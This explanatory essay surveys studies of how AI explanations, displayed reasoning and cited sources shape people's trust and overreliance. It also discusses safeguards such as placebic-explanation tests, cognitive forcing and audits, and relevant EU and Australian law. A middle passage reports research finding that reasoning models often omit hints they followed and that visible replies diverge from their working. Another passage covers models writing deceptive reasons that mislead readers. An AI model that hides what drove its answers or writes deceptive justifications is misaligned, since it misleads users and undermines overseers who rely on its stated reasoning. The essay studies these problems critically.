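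The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, people would make the most correct decisions with sources alone when the chatbot was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. With a more accurate chatbot, they would do better with both explanations and sources. At 90 per cent accuracy, they would decide correctly about 74 per cent of the time with both and 69 per cent with sources alone. A provider could therefore have good reason to show both, even though people would then catch fewer of the chatbot's mistakes.

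Sources also affected people who never opened them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Yet people opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People followed the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. The contradictions seem to have alerted some people, but most missed or ignored them. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so people may also have found those three wrong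 answers less believable for other reasons.

### Showing the reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice flaws in a chatbot's displayed reasoning. The 68 participants each asked a simulated chatbot six factual questions and saw its answers with step-by-step reasoning. In half the cases, the reasoning contained a deliberate error. For example, the chatbot correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning began by placing Miami in California.

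The researchers also varied whether the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), a statement of doubt, or neither.

| Version of the reasoning | Trust in the answer (1 to 5) | Accepted the answer | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |
| With stated certainty | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
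| With neither | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
| With stated doubt | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |

Participants responded to errors, and several described checking the steps one by one. But replacing a sentence of doubt with one of certainty raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, while replacing flawed reasoning with correct reasoning raised it by 8. Neither sentence indicated whether the reasoning was sound, because the researchers paired each one equally often with correct and flawed reasoning. A provider could add a sentence of certainty to every answer, including those with flawed reasoning.

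The 86 per cent doesn't measure overreliance. In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the reasoning was wrong, so anyone who accepted it made the right decision. All participants also had access to some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether displaying reasoning raises trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that included answers without explanations. Displayed reasoning made people significantly more likely to trust wrong answers, and so did explanations written after the answer.

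Sun and colleagues showed the reasoning to one group immediately, to another after a short delay, and to a third only if they pressed a button. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but each had only 22 or 23 people, too few to detect a moderate difference. The researchers do not report how many people in the third group pressed the button, which would have helped to show whether reasoning increases trust among people who never read it.

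Someone who checks every step of a chatbot's visible reasoning may still not be checking what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as unfaithful when the model gets from question to answer by a route that bypasses the written steps. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint that points to a particular answer and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher faithfulness, but the figure was 69.7 per cent with one automated scoring method and 82.6 per cent with another. The visible reply may also reveal less than the model's longer working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which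 12 models had followed a misleading hint, and found that the working and the visible reply diverged in 55.4 per cent of them, with rates for individual models from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that models also produce unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Displayed reasoning can therefore reveal what influenced an answer, but if it doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that there was none.

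### False reasons for believing headlines

Language models can also write reasons for a falsehood on request. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI and could change their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Each participant got some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, which called true headlines false and false headlines true.

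The table shows the estimated effects on people's belief in the headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a deceptive reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect in both columns. In Khanna and colleagues' study of medical students, wrong advice likewise did most of the damage, and the reasons added to it. The estimates in the two columns appear to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback, because every participant got one or the other on each headline. If so, part of the effect beyond the label's may come from honest reasons helping people rather than deceptive ones misleading them.

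Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison. The difference may arise because people's first ratings tend to be closer to the truth, so they can move further away from it than towards it. Someone who rates a true headline 4, for example, can move up by only one point after honest feedback but down by three after deceptive feedback.

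The researchers then looked at whether the reasons were logically valid, meaning that the label would have to be right if the reason were true. For example, if an invented false headline is "City bans bicycles", the reason in "This is true because the council has outlawed all cycling in the city" is valid, even though the council did no such thing. The reason in "This is true because the city has many cyclists" is invalid, because a city can have many cyclists without banning bicycles.

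People believed false headlines less when the deceptive reason was invalid (an estimated effect of −0.35). Danry and colleagues conclude that a deceptive reason for a false headline has to be logical to work. Invalid reasons did not protect people in this way when the headline was true. The estimate of −0.31 would mean that they misled people slightly more, but it could easily be due to chance. People also can't detect an invented fact in a valid argument, such as the council's decision, by checking the logic alone.

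People who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline with a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so the explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

In Spillner and colleagues' song-contest experiment, false reasons changed few minds, perhaps because participants could listen to each song and form their own opinion. A person reading an unfamiliar headline has less information to judge it by, and the AI's feedback gave Danry's participants no sources to check.

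### When a checked source protects people

Kim and colleagues' experiment offers the best evidence that checking helps. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0 per cent of the questions right. Those who had sources but didn't open them got 24.2 per cent right, and those without sources got 19.5 per cent. The people who opened sources chose to do so, and may already have been more careful. They still got most of these questions wrong, even though the researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate.

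Across right and wrong chatbot answers, people who opened a source were correct 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for those who did not. They also took about a minute longer. If the sources caused the whole difference, opening one would be worthwhile when a right answer was worth more than about nine and a half minutes of a person's time. Most questions about medicines would meet that threshold, but most trivia questions would not.

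Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. She accepted ChatGPT's answer until a source showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

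The source helped her because it was independent of ChatGPT and stated a fact she could compare directly with the answer. Displayed reasoning comes from the same model as the answer, so an error about the size of the board could affect both. A page that someone else wrote is less likely to contain the same error.

Whether checking a chatbot's sources protects a user from its mistakes depends on the quality of those sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI search refers people to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional search does. A user who opens a low-credibility source may find that it confirms the chatbot's mistake.

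Showing people the evidence may not be enough to change how much they rely on a chatbot's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface of the same name that links each claim in an answer to evidence in research papers. Among 26 people, it lowered reported trust but did not significantly change reliance. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

Nor can a source reveal a hidden commission, since every fact in a sponsored recommendation may be true.

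## Safeguards against unearned trust

A company can reduce unearned trust by testing how its explanations affect people, designing them to encourage checking, and letting outsiders examine them. The law can require some of these steps.

### Testing explanations before release

Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing a real explanation with no explanation and with a placebic one, which gives no real information. If people trust the system as much with the placebic version, their trust probably did not come from the real explanation's content.

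The test should also measure how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In this invented example, three groups of loan officers use software that is right 80 per cent of the time.

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Followed right advice | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Followed wrong advice | 40% | 52% | 54% |
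| Made the right decision | 68% | 72% | 73% |

The placebic explanation produced most of the gains in both trust and accuracy. If the company compared only the first and last columns, it could announce that its own explanation raised trust by 0.7 points and accuracy by 5 percentage points.

The real explanation also made officers slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. They followed right advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice without it, but only 26 points more often with it. They still made more right decisions with the explanation because they followed the software more and the software was usually right. If the software's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent, they would do better with no explanation. An explanation that exposed the software's mistakes would widen the gap between how often officers followed right and wrong advice. If they followed 80 per cent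 of right advice but only 25 per cent of wrong advice, they would make the right decision 79 per cent of the time.

This test is useful both to people who favour offering explanations and to people who fear manipulation, because it separates explanations that inform from those that only reassure. It can be expensive. If each officer saw one piece of wrong advice, the company would need about 270 officers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 52 per cent. The placebic version must also contain no information, unlike the nutrition app's, which promised the best result. The test does not show whether an explanation is true, since a false one could pass if it happened to improve decisions.

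### Making explanations easier to check

If people skip explanations because checking them takes too long, designers can make checking quicker. This reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with text by asking 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and a third group saw a language model's explanation.

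The last row of the table is a calculation from the averages that Irons and colleagues report.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers that people caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

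People with AI explanations accepted many wrong answers but also nearly all the right ones, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the harm.

The explanations were one-sided because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. They told participants, however, that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A model that argued both sides might have misled fewer people. The passages gave people evidence without a verdict, but also made them too suspicious. People accepted only 65 per cent of the answers, although 70 per cent were right. Three passages may also leave out something important when an answer draws on the whole article.

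Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened the material, so their results support giving passages to people who will look at them but provide no evidence about people who won't.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that stop people from accepting advice immediately. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, and was right about which ingredient to replace 75 per cent of the time.

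One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The table covers the meals where the AI was wrong.

| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
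| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people still did much better on these meals without AI. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing designs and 56 per cent with ordinary ones, so forcing probably also led them to reject slightly more correct advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works best. In Khanna and colleagues' study, medical students also gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but wrong advice still misled them badly.

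Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

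In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and others answered questions about what would happen if one of its steps changed. The assumptions group accepted flawed work less often than the group asked about changes, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumption questions to less accurate reviews. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that either kind of question helps people review AI work.

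Forcing takes time and annoys people. A 30-second wait on each case would add 50 minutes to the day of a loan officer who handles 100 cases. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by satisfaction ratings could easily end up with one that lets more errors through.

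Forcing also mostly benefited people who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a short questionnaire. Among them, it cut the share who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the others, the share fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be due to chance. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), an interviewee expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate such designs but most consumers to abandon them. Forcing therefore seems more practical for loan officers than for people choosing films.

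### Showing explanations only when they matter

A system can also reserve people's attention for the cases that most need it, which fits the view that most explanations are not worth reading. Suppose software advises on 1,000 loans and gets 100 wrong, and the 200 cases it flags as least certain include 60 of those errors. If officers take a minute to read each explanation and notice half of the errors they read about, they would catch 30 errors in 200 minutes by reading only the flagged cases, compared with 50 errors in 1,000 minutes by reading them all.

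| Explanations that officers read | Errors found | Reading time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 20 minutes |
| The 200 flagged ones | 30 | Just under 7 minutes |

Flagging makes each minute of reading about three times as productive, but nobody checks the other 40 errors. Officers may even trust those cases more because they are unflagged. Uncertainty displays may also increase reliance on the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one kind of display reported relying on the AI more than the comparison group did.

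In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used people's trust in an AI to decide when to show them an explanation and what kind. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and gave a final answer, then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing fictional patients.

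Without explanations from the AI, doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then made the AI adapt its explanations to each person's trust. It gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across versions of the experiment, this reduced inappropriate reliance (overreliance plus underreliance) by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent. The approach also worked when a real language model replaced the simulated AI, in a test with 30 people in each group.

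| | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers that were right when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The timing of the explanations mattered. Doctors who saw supporting reasons with every diagnosis became less accurate.

A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help. The message was false, because the AI did no extra thinking. A company that used it as a safeguard would be giving users a misleading explanation.

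This method would be hard to use in ordinary products because few users would rate their trust after every answer, and many never learn whether the advice was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from each person's record with the AI, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. None of their estimates reliably identified moments of high or low trust. High trust may also be justified when an AI is far more accurate than its user.

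A company could abuse the same method by giving extra reasons to customers who doubt a recommendation and never showing the opposing reasons to those who trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the method to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders can compare the explanations given to many users and find contradictions that no single user could see, such as Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs. They can also compare explanations with known facts, as Mousavi and colleagues did with TikTok. These checks require volunteers or test accounts, but not the company's permission. Volunteers may not be typical users, and the explanations they receive can reveal private information.

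An auditor with access to the system can test whether its explanations are faithful. If two missed payments supposedly lowered an applicant's score by 31 points, rerunning the application without them should raise the score by about 31. Checking only whether the decision changes would be less informative, because the software might still refuse an applicant with other serious problems.

The auditor does not have to test every explanation. If 2 per cent of them are false, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The lender must store its explanations, let the auditor choose the sample, and provide the same software that its customers use. Otherwise the lender could hand over only accurate explanations or a cleaned-up copy of the software. Audits also take skilled staff, and companies may resist them to protect trade secrets.

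These checks do most for the view that unread explanations are worth offering, which depends on somebody catching false ones.

An auditor could also publish how often a system's advice is right. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market in *When Life Gives You AI*. In each round, people could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, although it improved results less when most were poor. One group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, which let them identify systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. They still handed over only about 58 per cent of their tasks, and did about 20 per cent worse than if they had handed over all of them.

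Published scores can also change companies' behaviour, for better or worse. Erlei and colleagues describe evidence that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices, and that public report cards led some healthcare providers to be selective about which patients they took. A software company might similarly aim its product at easy cases to improve its score.

### What the law requires

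Since February 2024, Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act has required platforms to explain their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must describe the main parameters, including which criteria matter most and why, and what options users have to change them. The rule covers platforms that carry other people's content or products, such as TikTok or an online marketplace, but probably not a film company that streams its own catalogue. Most small companies are exempt.

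Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish a general description of the criteria behind their recommendations. A true description would satisfy the article even if nobody read it. A line such as "Recommended because it suits your profile" would fall short because it identifies no criteria. Platforms don't have to explain each recommendation, so one could comply fully and still leave a user wondering why it showed her a particular video.

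Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a false explanation that pushed someone into a ruinous loan, but almost certainly not a false reason for choosing a coffee. Article 5 does not require anyone to provide an explanation, so it does not apply to true explanations that people skip.

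Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about her. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right could help someone who is refused a loan.

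It is unclear whether she can use this right in December 2026. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a start date of 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, amendments in July 2026 postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and a bank could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. EU data-protection law separately gives people some rights to information about automated decisions.

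A placebic explanation would not satisfy Article 86 because it is not meaningful. A false explanation should not satisfy it either, but an applicant who received one could not easily find out that it was false. A true explanation would comply even if the applicant never read it. Applicants also have to ask for an explanation, so the right helps people who suspect a mistake more than people who don't.

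General bans on misleading consumers can also cover false explanations. In *ACCC v Trivago*, Australia's consumer regulator sued a hotel-comparison site that had told users it would help them find the cheapest rates. The site's algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago, and the offers it highlighted were often not the cheapest. The Federal Court ruled against Trivago in 2020 and fined it A$44.7 million in 2022.

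Trivago's highlighted offers resemble the headphones that an assistant recommends because they earn a larger commission. The regulator did not have to show that particular users had relied on Trivago's claim, because Australian law bans conduct that is likely to mislead. But it did need expert evidence about how the algorithm worked, and the court fined Trivago almost four years after the regulator sued.

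### If nobody reads the explanation

Some safeguards fail when people skip explanations, while others still protect them.

| Safeguard | Effect if users never read the explanation |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a placebic explanation | Still reveals whether an explanation's presence raises trust |
| Explanations that are easier to check | None |
| Deciding first, or a forced pause | May still help, because people can think about the advice itself |
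| Reasons for and against, adapted to trust | None |
| Comparisons across users and faithfulness audits | Still catch false explanations, because outsiders do the checking |
| Published accuracy | Still helps people who see the figure |
| Legal duties and bans | Still deter false explanations if someone enforces them |

An audit can confirm that an explanation is faithful, but if the bank's record of missed payments is wrong, someone who knows the applicant's history still has to read the table to catch the error.
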